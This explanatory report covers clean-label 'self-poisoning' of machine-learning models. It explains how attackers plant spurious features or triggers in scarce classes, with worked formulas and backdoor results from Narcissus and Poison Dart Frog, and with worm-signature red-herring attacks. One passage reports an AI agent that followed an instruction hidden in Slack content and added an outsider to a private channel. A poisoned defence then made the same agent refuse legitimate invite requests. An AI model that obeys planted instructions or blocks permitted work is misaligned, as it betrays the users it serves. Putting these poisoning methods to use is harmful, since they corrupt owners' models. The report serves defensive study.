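# Self-poisoning attacks: how scarce training data lets an attacker poison a model through its owner's own data collection

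## How a system owner comes to train on an attacker's data

In a self-poisoning attack, the owner of a machine-learning system collects an attacker's material and trains on it. Without breaking into the system, the attacker leaves examples where the owner already looks for data, and relies on the owner to collect them, describe them correctly and train the next version of the model on them. The model is most vulnerable on subjects where the owner has little data, because a few dozen outside examples can make up most of what it learns from on those subjects.

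### Training, labels and retraining

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A classifier, for instance, assigns an input such as a photograph or an email to a class such as "stop sign" or "spam". To build one, the owner collects examples and gives each a label, the name of its class. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, so that the model's answers match the labels as often as possible.

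Nobody specifies which properties of an example matter, so the algorithm can learn to rely on any that help predict the label, including some that have nothing to do with the class. If the photographs of cows all show grass, a model can score well by detecting grass. A spurious feature is a property like this, which accompanies a class in the training data but isn't part of what makes it that class. Most datasets contain a few by accident, and a self-poisoning attacker adds one deliberately.

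Trained models can also become less accurate as their inputs change, for example when spammers change their wording, shops bring in new products or a car maker enters a country with different road signs. Owners therefore repeatedly collect inputs from the field, label them, retrain the model and redeploy it. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) points out that owners usually keep the original training set confidential and guard it well, but anyone who can feed inputs to the running system can contribute to the next round of training. The paper's examples are face recognition that adapts to its users, malware classification and spam detection.

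Many organisations also cannot afford to gather and label all their data themselves, so they take data from outside sources that they have no reason to trust, according to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) distinguishes active and passive ways for an attacker to reach such an owner. An active attacker sends samples straight to whatever gathers them, such as a chatbot, a spam filter or a database of user profiles, while a passive attacker puts them on the web and waits for them to be collected.

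### Poison, triggers and honest labels

Data poisoning means changing what a model learns by influencing its training data. Cinà and colleagues sort the attacks by aim. Indiscriminate poisoning reduces the model's overall performance, while targeted poisoning makes it fail on specific inputs the attacker chose beforehand. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a pattern, object or phrase. Without the trigger the model works normally, so the owner's routine tests don't reveal the backdoor.

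An article from the U.S. Naval Institute gives an example with road signs. A self-driving car's model learns to associate a certain pattern with stop signs, and the speed-limit signs in its training set don't have the pattern. When somebody later puts the pattern on a real speed-limit sign, the car brakes in the middle of the highway.

In much of the early work on backdoors, the attacker also wrote the label. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) labels every poisoned sample with the class the attacker wants the model to output later. A person who looks at such a sample has a fair chance of noticing that the label doesn't match the picture. In a clean-label attack the label is correct, so there is no mismatch to notice. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training sets, calls clean-label attacks the stealthier kind for this reason.

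Self-poisoning has to use clean-label poison because the attacker doesn't assign the labels. The attack relies on an accurate labeller, since a careless one who scattered wrong labels across the attacker's examples would weaken the association the attacker is trying to plant.

### The attack in five steps

In a hypothetical case, an online marketplace uses an image classifier to stop the sale of banned goods, and a new law has just protected a rare orchid.

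1. The owner lacks data. The marketplace has forty clean photographs of the orchid, against tens of thousands for the goods that it has policed for years. The orchid is a scarce class: a category, subject or setting for which the owner has few clean training examples.

2. The attacker supplies examples. A smuggler posts sixty listings of the real orchid and photographs every plant on the same blue cloth. It expects to lose these listings, which are the price of the attack.

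3. The owner collects the examples and labels them honestly. Moderators recognise the plant, take the listings down and file the photographs under "protected orchid". Every label is right.

4. Retraining absorbs the spurious feature. Sixty of the hundred orchid photographs now show blue cloth, no other class does, and a patch of blue is an easier pattern to detect than the shape of a petal. If the marketplace tests the new model on photographs held back from the same hundred, most of the test pictures show the cloth too, so the score may well look excellent. The model then goes live.

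5. The attacker adds, drops or swaps the feature. The smuggler can now decide, listing by listing, whether a photograph contains the thing that the model has learned to look for.

The smuggler's obvious move is to drop the cloth and photograph its orchids on a bare table, where a model that relied on the cloth misses them. Cinà and colleagues would class this as an integrity violation, in which malicious activity evades detection while the system otherwise runs as usual. It is not strictly a backdoor, since the absence of a feature causes the failure.

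Adding the cloth does open a backdoor. Somebody who photographs lawful houseplants on blue cloth, or who persuades a competitor to buy the same backdrop, can get innocent listings blocked. This is an availability violation because legitimate users lose the service. A swap takes more preparation, because the smuggler would have to train the model to associate blue cloth with the orchid and, through a second batch of honest listings, green cloth with a lawful plant. An orchid on green cloth would then lack the feature of its own class and have the lawful plant's instead.

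A spam filter can be poisoned through the middle steps of this sequence even when data isn't scarce. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, describes an attacker who writes emails that read like ordinary correspondence and sends them from a blacklisted address. The filter's owner labels them as spam because of the sender and trains on them, so the filter starts to treat ordinary wording as a sign of spam. The attacker never touches the owner's files, and the labels follow the owner's own rule. But spam is very plentiful, so the other messages in the mailbox dilute the attacker's.

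Step four has a parallel in spacecraft security. *On-Board Values Obfuscation*, an entry in SPARTA, a public catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, describes operators who train anomaly detectors on tainted data and unknowingly deliver the attack themselves by shipping the detectors as routine updates. The adversary then presents the trigger it prepared.

### What the attacker controls, knows and cannot reach

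The attacker controls only its own examples and, in step five, its own inputs to the deployed model. It decides what both look like, as well as how many examples it offers and when.

The attacker cannot read or change the model's weights, alter the training code, or write labels. It cannot edit or delete the owner's stored data, so the forty clean orchid photographs remain. It also cannot make the owner collect its examples, and it does not learn for certain how many survived filtering or when the next training run will happen. Each of the five steps can fail for reasons the attacker never finds out.

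Published threat models are often similar to this one but give the attacker slightly more power. *Mirage* (2026) describes a backdoor against detectors that find objects in laser scans. The adversary attaches a physical patch to an object, leaves every label alone, and has no control over the training procedure, the sensor or the software. But it may insert its samples by compromising the data collection or the distribution of a third-party dataset, whereas a self-poisoner has to get its samples in through a collection process that works as the owner intended. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), the adversary also has no access to the model or the training procedure, but it can replace a fraction of the existing images and relabel them, neither of which a self-poisoner can do.

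Real incidents include both self-poisoning and ordinary poisoning. Cinà and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was meant to learn language from its users and learned offensive statements from them. Microsoft gathered that material itself, though nobody labelled it before the model learned from it. They also mention extremists who submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels under a false, antisemitic tag to poison Google's image search. That case is ordinary poisoning because the attackers wrote the label.

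As for knowledge, the survey asks what an attacker knows about the training data, about the model and about the inputs that the model should later get wrong. A self-poisoner needs surprisingly little on the first two counts. It has to know that the owner is short of examples of something, where the owner looks for them and roughly how the labellers will judge what they find. It may know more, for instance if the owner has published its architecture or relies on public datasets, and it could then train a substitute model and rehearse on that, which is how most poisoning attacks without inside knowledge proceed. On the third count it starts with an advantage. Some attacks only work if the attacker knows the test inputs beforehand, and here the attacker makes those inputs itself. (The FAIL model, a general framework for both evasion and poisoning attacks, grades an attacker's knowledge and power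 more finely.)

*Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* notes that retraining gives an outsider a way to attack a model, but that the outsider lacks essential knowledge of it. How much this limits the attacker probably depends on the feature. A pattern of faint pixel changes computed against one network may have no effect on another, whereas nearly any image classifier can detect a blue cloth.

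A serious objection to calling any of this poison is that if the attacker supplies true examples of the banned thing and the owner labels them correctly, the owner has gained data it badly needed. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) takes roughly this view. Its experiment adds malicious files, altered to fool a classifier, to a training set and varies the fraction that is mislabelled. When every added file is correctly labelled malicious, the paper regards the result as essentially adversarial training, the standard practice of training on attack samples to harden a model. Poisoning is at its maximum when every added file is labelled "benign".

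The objection holds when the attacker's later inputs resemble the ones it gave away. If the owner labels a file that was altered to evade a detector, training on it teaches the detector about that alteration. The smuggler, however, chose the cloth planning to stop using it. The labels are just as correct, but what the model learns from them stops applying when the smuggler changes the backdrop. A moderator looking at a single photograph cannot tell which case it belongs to. Adversaries who supply correctly labelled but misleading samples have long been known in computer security, and work on worm signatures described them in 2006.

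### Three things that self-poisoning is not

People most easily confuse self-poisoning with evasion, because both end with an altered input. The textbook distinction, given in eCampusOntario's chapter on poisoning, is that evasion modifies only the test instance, while poisoning manipulates what the model learns. An evader has to find a weakness that the model already has and alter an input until the model gets it wrong. A self-poisoner plants the weakness first, so it needs access both before and after a training run.

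Lu and colleagues distinguish injecting new samples from perturbing the training data already there. An attacker can inject samples without breaching the owner's database, but perturbing existing data requires a compromised database, so they consider it perhaps less realistic. An attacker who tampers with stored data can corrupt every example, while one who can only add samples leaves the clean ones intact and so can't make a class entirely poisoned unless the owner had no examples of it to begin with.

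A model can also spoil its own training data without an adversary. The University of Toronto's *Training AI on machine-generated text could lead to ‘model collapse,’ researchers warn* describes a preprint about language models that learn from text written by earlier models. Their predictions drift away from reality, which Nicolas Papernot, one of the researchers, compares to photocopying. Recommendation systems can have a milder version of this problem. *Training Data Self-Poisoning* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, gives the example of a music service that never shows a listener any jazz. The listener never clicks on jazz, and the next training set records this as a lack of interest. The post also reports that the delivery company Glovo audited its more than 120 production models and found that over half collected feedback almost exclusively on outcomes they were already optimising for.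 Such loops seem to be common, so a model that gets worse after retraining is not necessarily under attack.

This report uses "self-poisoning" as a descriptive name for an attack in which the victim collects, honestly labels and trains on an adversary's examples. The term is not established, and no paper appears to have introduced it with this meaning. Elsewhere, the word tends to mean that a system harms itself without an attacker's help. The blog post uses it in that sense. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) does too, applying it to a security system that mistakes legitimate behaviour for an attack and learns a bad rule from its own false alarm.

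The main experiment in that paper comes much closer to the attack described here, though Noor and Jiang do not apply the word to it. They studied SED, a defence for AI agents, which are language models that can read messages and take actions for a user. SED monitors an agent's actions, judges whether an episode was harmful and writes a security rule for the future. The researchers hid an instruction in content that an agent would read in a simulated Slack workspace, and the agent followed it by adding an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly judged the episode harmful, but then wrote a rule so broad that it treated ordinary membership changes as dangerous.

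One such episode was enough to make SED block legitimate requests. Over ten runs, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to invite or add people with a clean version of SED, but only 18 (36%) with the poisoned version. The poisoned figure was 52% in a second batch, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In the main comparison, though, every poisoned run refused at least one legitimate request and no clean run did. The agent did no worse on unrelated tasks, and the defence did not get weaker, as none of 60 further injection attempts succeeded.

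This roughly matches step four. The system judged the example correctly but drew the wrong lesson from it, and had no legitimate membership request on record to compare it with. The match is incomplete because SED stores written rules rather than retraining a model's weights, and because the attack only starts if the agent follows the hidden instruction. Three other models that Noor and Jiang tried (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3) did not follow it. The test was also small, with five legitimate tasks repeated ten times.

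### The poison share of a class

Papers on poisoning commonly describe the attack as an addition. In the notation of *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the owner has a clean training set D, the adversary contributes a set D_p of m poisoned points, and the owner, who does not know the difference, fits the model to the two together. The usual way to express the size of the attack is to divide m by the size of the whole dataset. For a scarce class that number is misleading. The more useful one is the poison share of the class, the poisoned examples divided by all training examples of that class:

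m / (n + m)

where n is the number of clean examples of the class and m the number of poisoned ones. The smuggler's sixty photographs come out very differently depending on what one divides them by.

| Where the 60 poisoned images sit | Clean images (n) | m / (n + m) | m / n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 0.006% |
| Well-stocked class | 50,000 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Scarce class | 40 | 60% | 150% |

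The share measures how much of the class a model could classify correctly in training from the spurious feature alone. A model that recognised only the blue cloth would get 60 of the 100 orchid photographs right. In a class with 50,000 clean images, it would get only 60 of 50,060 right, and would have to learn what the plant looks like to classify the rest. This matters most when the feature is dropped, because a model that has learned what the plant looks like can still recognise it on a bare table.

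Adding the feature, by contrast, depends on how reliably the cloth predicts the class. If no other class contains the cloth, it predicts "orchid" perfectly whether the orchid class has few examples or many, so a low poison share does not prove that a model is safe from backdoors. Experiments on class size are needed to show how the two effects work in real networks.

Rearranging the formula gives m = s·n / (1 − s), the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs to reach a share s of a class with n clean ones. A 60% share takes 60 poisoned images when the owner has 40 clean images, and 75,000 when the owner has 50,000. To dilute those 60 images to 1% of the class, the marketplace would need 5,940 clean photographs of the orchid, 5,900 more than it has.

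Percentages from different papers do not always measure the same thing. Lu and colleagues divide the amount of poison by the amount of clean data, and this ratio, shown in the last column of the table, can exceed 100%. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* counts the fraction of existing samples that the attacker replaces, so the dataset stays the same size and loses clean examples as the poison grows. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of backdoors in small add-ons to language models, adds k poisoned examples to n clean ones, for a total of n + k, to hold the model's exposure to clean data constant and isolate the effect of the poison. Its poisoned examples carry false labels, unlike a self-poisoner's, but its way of counting is the one that fits an attacker who cannot delete data.

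Dataset-wide figures can also hide how concentrated an attack might be. *SAGE* cites a finding by Carlini and colleagues that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale collection such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains that the collection still linked to. That is 40,000 of 400 million images. They would be hard to notice if spread across the whole dataset, but if they all showed one subject with few photos, they could easily outnumber the clean images of it.

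## How many poisoned examples a rare class takes

The poison-share formula gives the number of poisoned images needed to reach a given share of a class, and that number is small for a rare class. Experiments are needed to find out what a model learns at that share, and most published ones used classes with hundreds or thousands of images.

### What a 70% share costs

In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a class an attacker must poison when the trigger is simple and the labels are correct. They used CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten equal classes, and tried to make a network classify any picture with the trigger as a bird. They added the trigger to some of the 5,000 bird pictures without changing the labels, trained the network, and then added the trigger to test pictures of other things. The attack success rate is the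 share of those test pictures that the network classified as birds.

None of three older methods worked well with less than 1% of the class poisoned. BadNets pastes a patch onto the picture, Blend mixes a pattern into it, and the label-consistent attack (LC) distorts the bird to make it harder to learn before adding its trigger. All three passed 90% success once 70% of the bird pictures carried the trigger. The share has to be so high because the poisoned pictures still show birds, so the network can get the label right without using the trigger.

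Zeng and colleagues altered pictures that were already in the dataset, which left 3,500 poisoned birds and 1,500 clean ones. A self-poisoner can only add images, so to reach the same 70% share it would need about 11,667 for a class with 5,000 clean images and 94 for a class with 40. If success depends only on that share, attacking the smaller class takes about 1/125 as many poisoned images.

The 90% figure applies to adding the feature to an ordinary picture. The orchid smuggler wants to leave it out, so the more relevant number is the network's accuracy on ordinary birds without a trigger, which fell from 94% to about 85%. Leaving out the patch would have kept the network from recognizing roughly one bird in seven, compared with one in seventeen before the attack. So even at a 70% share, 1,500 clean pictures were enough to teach the network what most birds look like. Forty clean photographs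 of an orchid would presumably teach it much less.

### Share or absolute number

The bird class always had 5,000 images, so 70% of it was always 3,500 images. This experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number. Experiments with groups of different sizes are more informative, but their results conflict.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* supports measuring the poison as a share of the group it targets. The attacker picks a natural group within the data and adds examples of it with a wrong label, so that the model misclassifies new members of the group but works normally elsewhere. The attack doesn't require changing any inputs at test time. The researchers found suitable groups by clustering images that a network represents in similar ways, and they set the size of each attack as a ratio to the size of the group. On CIFAR-10, with a large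 pre-trained network and one poisoned image for every clean one in the group, accuracy fell by an average of 62 percentage points in the five worst-hit groups and by about 1 point elsewhere. The worst-hit group, which had only about 144 images, lost 74 points.

The researchers also divided the data into 50, 100, 200 and 400 clusters and saw little difference in the results. For the 25,000 CIFAR-10 images they trained on, going from 50 to 400 clusters shrinks the average group from 500 images to about 62. An attacker who keeps the ratio constant therefore needs an eighth of the poison for similar damage. The damage at a given ratio also varied between datasets. At one poisoned example per clean one, the five worst-hit groups lost 39 points in a set of face photographs and 13 in a set of film reviews.

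All these labels were false, so an honest labeller would have corrected them. When poisoned examples are correctly labelled, their absolute number seems to matter more. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses long-tailed data, in which a few "head" classes have most of the examples and the "tail" classes have few. The largest class is 50 times the size of the smallest in its version of CIFAR-10, and 10 times in its version of CIFAR-100. If the largest classes kept all their images, the smallest had 100 images in CIFAR-10 and 50 in CIFAR-100.

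They ran two clean-label attacks, LC and SIG. SIG overlays a wave pattern on the picture. Within each dataset, they poisoned the same share of the target class (the class the attacker wanted the model to output), whatever its size. The table gives the average attack success rate by target class size.

| Attack | Dataset | Share of class poisoned | Large target class | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
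| LC | Uneven CIFAR-10 | 50% | 87% | 95% | 34% |
| SIG | Uneven CIFAR-10 | 50% | 91% | 85% | 41% |
| LC | Uneven CIFAR-100 | 80% | 41% | 47% | 5% |
| SIG | Uneven CIFAR-100 | 80% | 96% | 92% | 90% |

In three of the four rows, poisoning the same share of a class achieved far less when the class was small. Pang and colleagues explain that a clean-label attacker can only use images of the target class, and a tail class has too few of them. The exception, SIG on CIFAR-100, matters because 80% of a class of 50 is only 40 images. The researchers had doubled the strength of the waves for that dataset, so a conspicuous feature may need only a few dozen examples if it appears in most of the class.

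Some of the gap between large and small classes may come from the training recipe rather than the number of images. Pang and colleagues trained with heavy data augmentation, which randomly transforms the training pictures, and its strength varied by class. Augmentation can disrupt a trigger. In one test of their own attack, the strongest setting did the most harm on small classes, although a second test with a different target class did not show this.

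A self-poisoner also escapes the limit that stopped these attacks, because it adds new images instead of altering existing ones. If the owner has 40 clean orchid images, the size of the class doesn't prevent a smuggler from supplying 40 more, or 400. When a class is small, the attacker doesn't need the thousands of images it would take to outweigh a large one. But it still needs enough examples to teach the model the feature, and for a weak trigger that minimum may exceed the number of clean images in the class.

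An experiment on a web-attack detector shows how easy it is to confuse the number of poisoned examples with their share of the training data. At a fixed poison ratio, the detector trained on less data was more robust. But a fixed ratio gives the attacker fewer samples when the dataset is smaller: 1% of 1,000 examples is 10, and 1% of 100,000 is 1,000. The result therefore doesn't count against the idea that scarcity helps the attacker, because the number of samples a real attacker has doesn't depend on how much data the victim has. A smuggler with sixty photographs has sixty whether the marketplace holds 40 clean ones or 50,000, and they make up a larger share of the smaller collection. The detector result does suggest that even a high poison ratio may not be enough when the dataset is so small that the ratio amounts to only a few examples.

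### Why random poisoning misses rare classes

Rare classes can also be hard to attack when the attacker wants the model to mistake rare objects for something else. In the usual backdoor attack with false labels, the attacker picks training pictures at random, adds the trigger and relabels them all as the target class. Poisoning 10% of the pictures this way alters about 500 from a class of 5,000 but only about 10 from a class of 100. The model then trains on very few rare objects with the trigger, so the trigger may not work on them later.

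This effect was small in the main tests by Pang and colleagues. An attack called IAB, which generates a different trigger for each picture, succeeded on 94% of pictures from large classes and 92% from small ones when the target was a large class. With a standard correction for class imbalance, the rates fell to 89% and 64%. Random selection therefore spreads an attacker's poisoned examples across classes in proportion to class size. A self-poisoner concentrates them by choosing the subject, and the owner's search for rare examples helps it.

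### Better pictures and better triggers

The 70% figure comes from simple triggers on randomly chosen pictures, and attackers can improve both the triggers and the choice of pictures. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies a supplier who provides the data for one class and knows nothing about the model or the other classes. In one example, similar to the orchid case, a project classifies plants from several countries, and a local supplier provides the data for each region's species.

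They reasoned that a network relies on the trigger when the rest of the picture is hard to learn, so the supplier should put the trigger on its least typical pictures. The supplier can find these without seeing the victim's data by running its own pictures through a publicly available network and measuring how far each one lies from its nearest neighbours in the same class. A picture of a bird in an unusual pose or against an odd background would probably lie far from its neighbours.

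In the 2024 preprint by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, putting a plain patch on random CIFAR-10 pictures gave success rates of 31%, 45% and 78% when 5%, 10% and 20% of the class was poisoned. When they used a network trained on labelled images to pick the hardest pictures, the rates rose to 90%, 92% and 99%, so 250 well-chosen pictures had a higher success rate than 1,000 random ones. On a second network architecture, poisoning a random 5% gave a 63% success rate, compared with 31% on the first, which suggests that no single percentage will hold across models.

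The results on uneven data make it hard to believe that the 5% result holds for a class with 40 clean pictures, where just three poisoned ones would be enough to make up 5% of the class. A class with 5,000 clean pictures would take 264. The attacker also has less to gain from choosing examples carefully in a class of 40, since most of them are probably hard for a network that has seen so few.

Thinly populated regions of the data are different from scarce classes, since an image of an unusual bird can be far from its neighbours even in a class of 5,000 images. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* doesn't show whether a self-poisoner needs fewer poisoned examples in such regions, because its adversary replaces existing images and changes their labels.

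Designing the trigger reduces the number of poisoned examples needed even more than choosing which pictures to poison does. For their attack, Narcissus, Zeng and colleagues trained a substitute network on examples of the target class and a separate set of public pictures. They then computed a faint pattern that raised the network's confidence that each bird picture showed a bird. The pattern concentrates features the network already uses to recognize the class, so the victim's model learns it easily. With 25 poisoned bird pictures, 0.5% of the class, Narcissus reached 97% success, while the three older methods reached between 1% and 3%.

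This kind of pattern also transfers well between networks. The researchers tried nine pairings of substitute and victim networks across three architectures, and the attack's success rate ranged from 82% to 100%. An attacker without inside knowledge of the model can therefore use faint pixel changes, at least when it can predict the general task. The changes must still survive the owner's collection process, which these tests did not examine because the poisoned pictures went straight into the dataset.

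*Poison Dart Frog* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs no training examples from the target class. The attacker knows only the name of the class, such as "frog". The attacker collects public pictures, trains a network to tell frogs from everything else, and computes a pattern that makes frogs unrecognisable to that network. When the pattern appears on correctly labelled frogs, the victim's model has few other features to associate with the label, so it learns the pattern. The attack performed about as well as Narcissus in the same tests.

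The results below include the poisoned share of the class, which is much larger than the share of the whole dataset that such papers usually emphasize. For PubFig (celebrity faces) and TSRD (traffic signs), the figures assume a class of average size.

| Attack | Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of class | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch, random pictures | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 20% | 78% |
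| Plain patch, hard pictures | CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5% | 90% |
| Narcissus | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.5% | 97% |
| Narcissus | Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 10% | 86% |
| Narcissus | PubFig | 3 | about 2% | 99.9% |
| Poison Dart Frog | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1% | 99% |
| Poison Dart Frog | Tiny-ImageNet | 25 | 5% | 78% |
| Poison Dart Frog | TSRD | 20 | about 28% | 73% |

The success rates don't consistently rise with either the number of poisoned images or their share. Three faces gave a higher success rate than 50 pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, and the experiment with the largest share had the lowest success rate. Zeng and colleagues suggest that faces are easier because they vary less than a wide range of objects and because the larger pictures have more room for the pattern. An attacker with a computed trigger hardly needs the class to be rare, since poisoning 25 images is feasible in a class of any size. Scarcity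 matters most to an attacker who uses a plain, visible feature such as a blue cloth, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

All these success rates also apply only to inputs with the trigger added. In the Narcissus test on CIFAR-10, accuracy on birds without the trigger stayed at about 94%, so a smuggler who left it out would have gained nothing. To make a model miss objects that carry no trigger, the attacker has to keep it from learning what those objects look like, and a handful of poisoned images cannot do that where clean examples are plentiful.

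### An impossibility result and its limits

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* proves that some attacks on small groups defeat every defence of a certain kind. The proof assumes that the data falls into k separate groups and that there are two possible labels. It also assumes that the learner knows each example's group and gives the whole group the label that most of its training examples carry. The paper calls such a learner locally dependent because it decides each group's label from that group's examples alone.

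The attacker takes the smallest group and adds a copy of every example in it with the opposite label. The data then supports both labels equally, with nothing to show which is genuine, so the learner can do no better than guess on that group. The smallest of k groups cannot contain more than n/k of the n training examples, so n/k poisoned examples always suffice. If the smallest group makes up a fraction w of the population, fewer than 2wn are enough with high probability. In the paper's example, with 1,000 training examples and five groups, the smallest making up 1% of the population, the n/k bound gives 200 poisoned examples and the 2wn bound gives 20.

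This is the clearest theoretical argument that scarce data makes poisoning easier, because the attacker needs only as many poisoned examples as there are clean examples in the smallest group. Real models don't follow the assumptions exactly. In the experiments, no group dropped to zero accuracy, even with two poisoned examples per clean one. The result also covers only automatic defences, so a person who checks a carefully labelled validation set may still be able to defend against the attack.

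In the experiments, TRIM, a defence that repeatedly discards the training examples the model fits worst, reduced the damage in one group of faces from 48 points to zero. In another group, it left the damage slightly higher, at 26 points instead of 24. When poison outnumbers clean data in a group, the model can fit the poison better, and TRIM then discards the genuine examples. Activation clustering, another defence, found every poisoned face but removed a quarter of the training set in the process, and the damage fell only from 22 points to 19.

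The proof doesn't apply when labels are honest, because it relies on copies with the opposite label, which a self-poisoner can't supply. A related argument still works. Suppose that the model treats "pictures with blue cloth" as a separate group, and that the marketplace had no such pictures before the attack. The smuggler's orchids then make up the entire group, and all of them are labelled "orchid". A learner that decides group by group will call everything on blue cloth an orchid, because it has no conflicting examples. Adding pictures of lawful plants on blue cloth would protect the marketplace, but adding more orchids on bare tables would not change the group's label.

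### When a single example is enough

In such an empty group, even one example could in principle decide the label. Linear regression and linear classification models multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Proofs from 2025 show that an attacker can similarly plant a backdoor in these models with one poisoned sample, with little or no harm to their normal work. In the simplest case, the backdoor uses a feature that no clean example has.

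The algebra for linear regression is short. Let the blue cloth be a feature with strength a in the poisoned picture and zero in all the others, and let b be the weight that the model gives it. The clean pictures contain no cloth, so they have no influence on b. Let r be the gap between the poisoned picture's label and the score that the rest of the model gives it. Training chooses b to close this gap, so ab = r and

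b = r / a

Predictions for pictures without the cloth don't change at all, which is why the owner's tests would find nothing.

A false label makes r large. If "orchid" counts as 1 and everything else as 0, a houseplant labelled as an orchid leaves a gap of nearly 1, which the model can learn to attribute to the cloth. With a correct label, r is only what the model hasn't yet learned about the real plant. A model trained on many orchid photographs might score a new orchid at 0.9 without the cloth, leaving a gap of 0.1. A model trained on few might score it at 0.3, leaving 0.7. If the model attributes that 0.7 to the cloth, adding the cloth to an ordinary houseplant is enough to push its score over a threshold of 0.5.

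This means scarcity can help an attacker even when the poisoned examples don't outnumber the clean ones. The model uses a spurious feature to fit whatever the genuine features don't explain, which is a lot in a poorly learned class. This is also consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that triggers work best on pictures that are hard to learn. But the calculation leaves out much of what deep networks do. They learn their own features and share them across classes, and their training usually discourages large weights, so a single correctly labeled picture should rarely be enough to poison the model.

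### What rebalancing does to the poison

Owners who know they have too few examples of a class often compensate during training. Otherwise the model can learn almost nothing about the orchid, since 100 photographs in a million barely affect its average error. One remedy is class-balanced sampling, which picks a class with equal probability and then picks a picture from that class.

Suppose the marketplace has 100 classes. Ordinary sampling draws the smuggler's 60 photographs 0.006% of the time. Balanced sampling devotes 1% of all draws to the orchid class, and 60% of those are poisoned, so poison now makes up 0.6% of training draws, a hundred times as much as before. In general, with K classes, the poison's share of the draws is

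(1 / K) × m / (n + m)

which no longer depends on the size of the whole dataset. In a million draws, the model sees each orchid photograph about 100 times. It sees a picture from a class of 50,000 only 0.2 times on average.

The blue-cloth calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose that training penalises large weights by adding λb² to the average squared error, and hold the rest of the model fixed. If poison makes up a fraction p of the draws, the cloth then fills only part of the gap r:

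pa² / (pa² + λ)

With the illustrative values a = 1 and λ = 0.001, the cloth fills 6% of the gap under ordinary sampling and 86% under balanced sampling. But balanced sampling gives the 40 clean orchids the same extra weight, so the model also learns the plant better and the gap should shrink. The poison share within the orchid class stays at 60%.

Pang and colleagues tested logit adjustment, which corrects for class frequency in the loss function, but did not test balanced sampling. On the uneven CIFAR-10, logit adjustment made all five attacks they tried less successful when the target was a large class, though mostly by small amounts. When the target was a small class, three of the five became more successful. SIG's success rate changed the most, rising from 41% to 73%, while LC's fell slightly, from 34% to 31%.

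The same correction made the model much better at recognising rare things without a trigger. In the SIG tests with a small target class, average accuracy across the four smallest classes rose from 58% to 81%. That average includes three unpoisoned classes, so it doesn't show exactly how much accuracy changed for the poisoned one. Still, it suggests that rebalancing can help a self-poisoner who adds the blue cloth to a lawful plant but hinder one who removes it from a smuggled orchid.

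## Worm signatures learned from the worm's own traffic

In the mid-2000s, security researchers studied a defender who starts with no clean samples, whereas the orchid smuggler's pictures were mixed with forty clean ones. A worm is a program that copies itself across a network by exploiting a flaw in server software. When a new worm appears, its author has designed every copy the defender can collect, so the poison share is 100% from the first sample.

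### How Polygraph wrote a signature

Network filters block known worms by searching traffic for a signature, a pattern of bytes that occurs in the worm and rarely elsewhere. Experts used to write signatures by hand, typically hours or days after a worm's release. Early automatic systems looked for one long string shared by all copies of the worm. A polymorphic worm defeats these systems by re-encoding itself, so each copy has different bytes.

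But a worm cannot change every part of its message, as Newsome, Karp and Song pointed out in *Polygraph* (2005). The message has to follow the server's protocol to reach the flaw, and it usually has to contain an address that redirects the server to the worm's code. These fixed pieces are short and can also appear in ordinary traffic, so the Polygraph system combined several in one signature. For a polymorphic version of the Lion worm, it used a two-byte string and a three-byte string. In a test set of a million ordinary requests, one string matched 0.0023% and the other 0.33%, but no request contained both.

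Polygraph takes a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool of traffic and extracts tokens, which are byte strings that recur in the suspicious pool. Its simplest signature, a conjunction, lists every token shared by all the suspicious samples, and the filter blocks a message only if the message contains all of them. A second type also requires the tokens to appear in a fixed order. The third, a Bayes signature, scores each token by how much more often it occurs in suspicious traffic than in innocuous, and blocks messages whose total score passes a threshold. All three methods found the correct signature in every trial with three or more samples of a single worm, but in none with only two, because two samples also share strings by chance.

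A separate tool first has to sort the traffic into the two pools. The most accurate method is to run the server under a monitor that detects when a message takes control of it. This is too slow to use on all traffic, but it gives the learner some samples with reliable labels.

### The red herring attack

A token can appear in every sample because the exploit needs it or because the worm's author added it, and a learner that only compares samples can't tell which. In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song used the term "delusive" for an adversary who takes advantage of this by supplying correctly labelled samples with misleading features. They also measured one such attack, the red herring, which they had mentioned in the Polygraph paper.

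Suppose an exploit needs two tokens, A and B, and the worm's author adds three useless ones, x, y and z, to every copy. The learner produces signatures that require every token its samples all share. Each time the learner publishes a signature, the worm drops one useless token.

| Round | Tokens in the worm | Signature in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, x, y, z | None | Gets through |
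| 2 | A, B, x, y | A, B, x, y, z | Gets through |
| 3 | A, B, x | A, B, x, y | Gets through |
| 4 | A, B | A, B, x | Gets through |
| 5 | A, B | A, B | Blocked |

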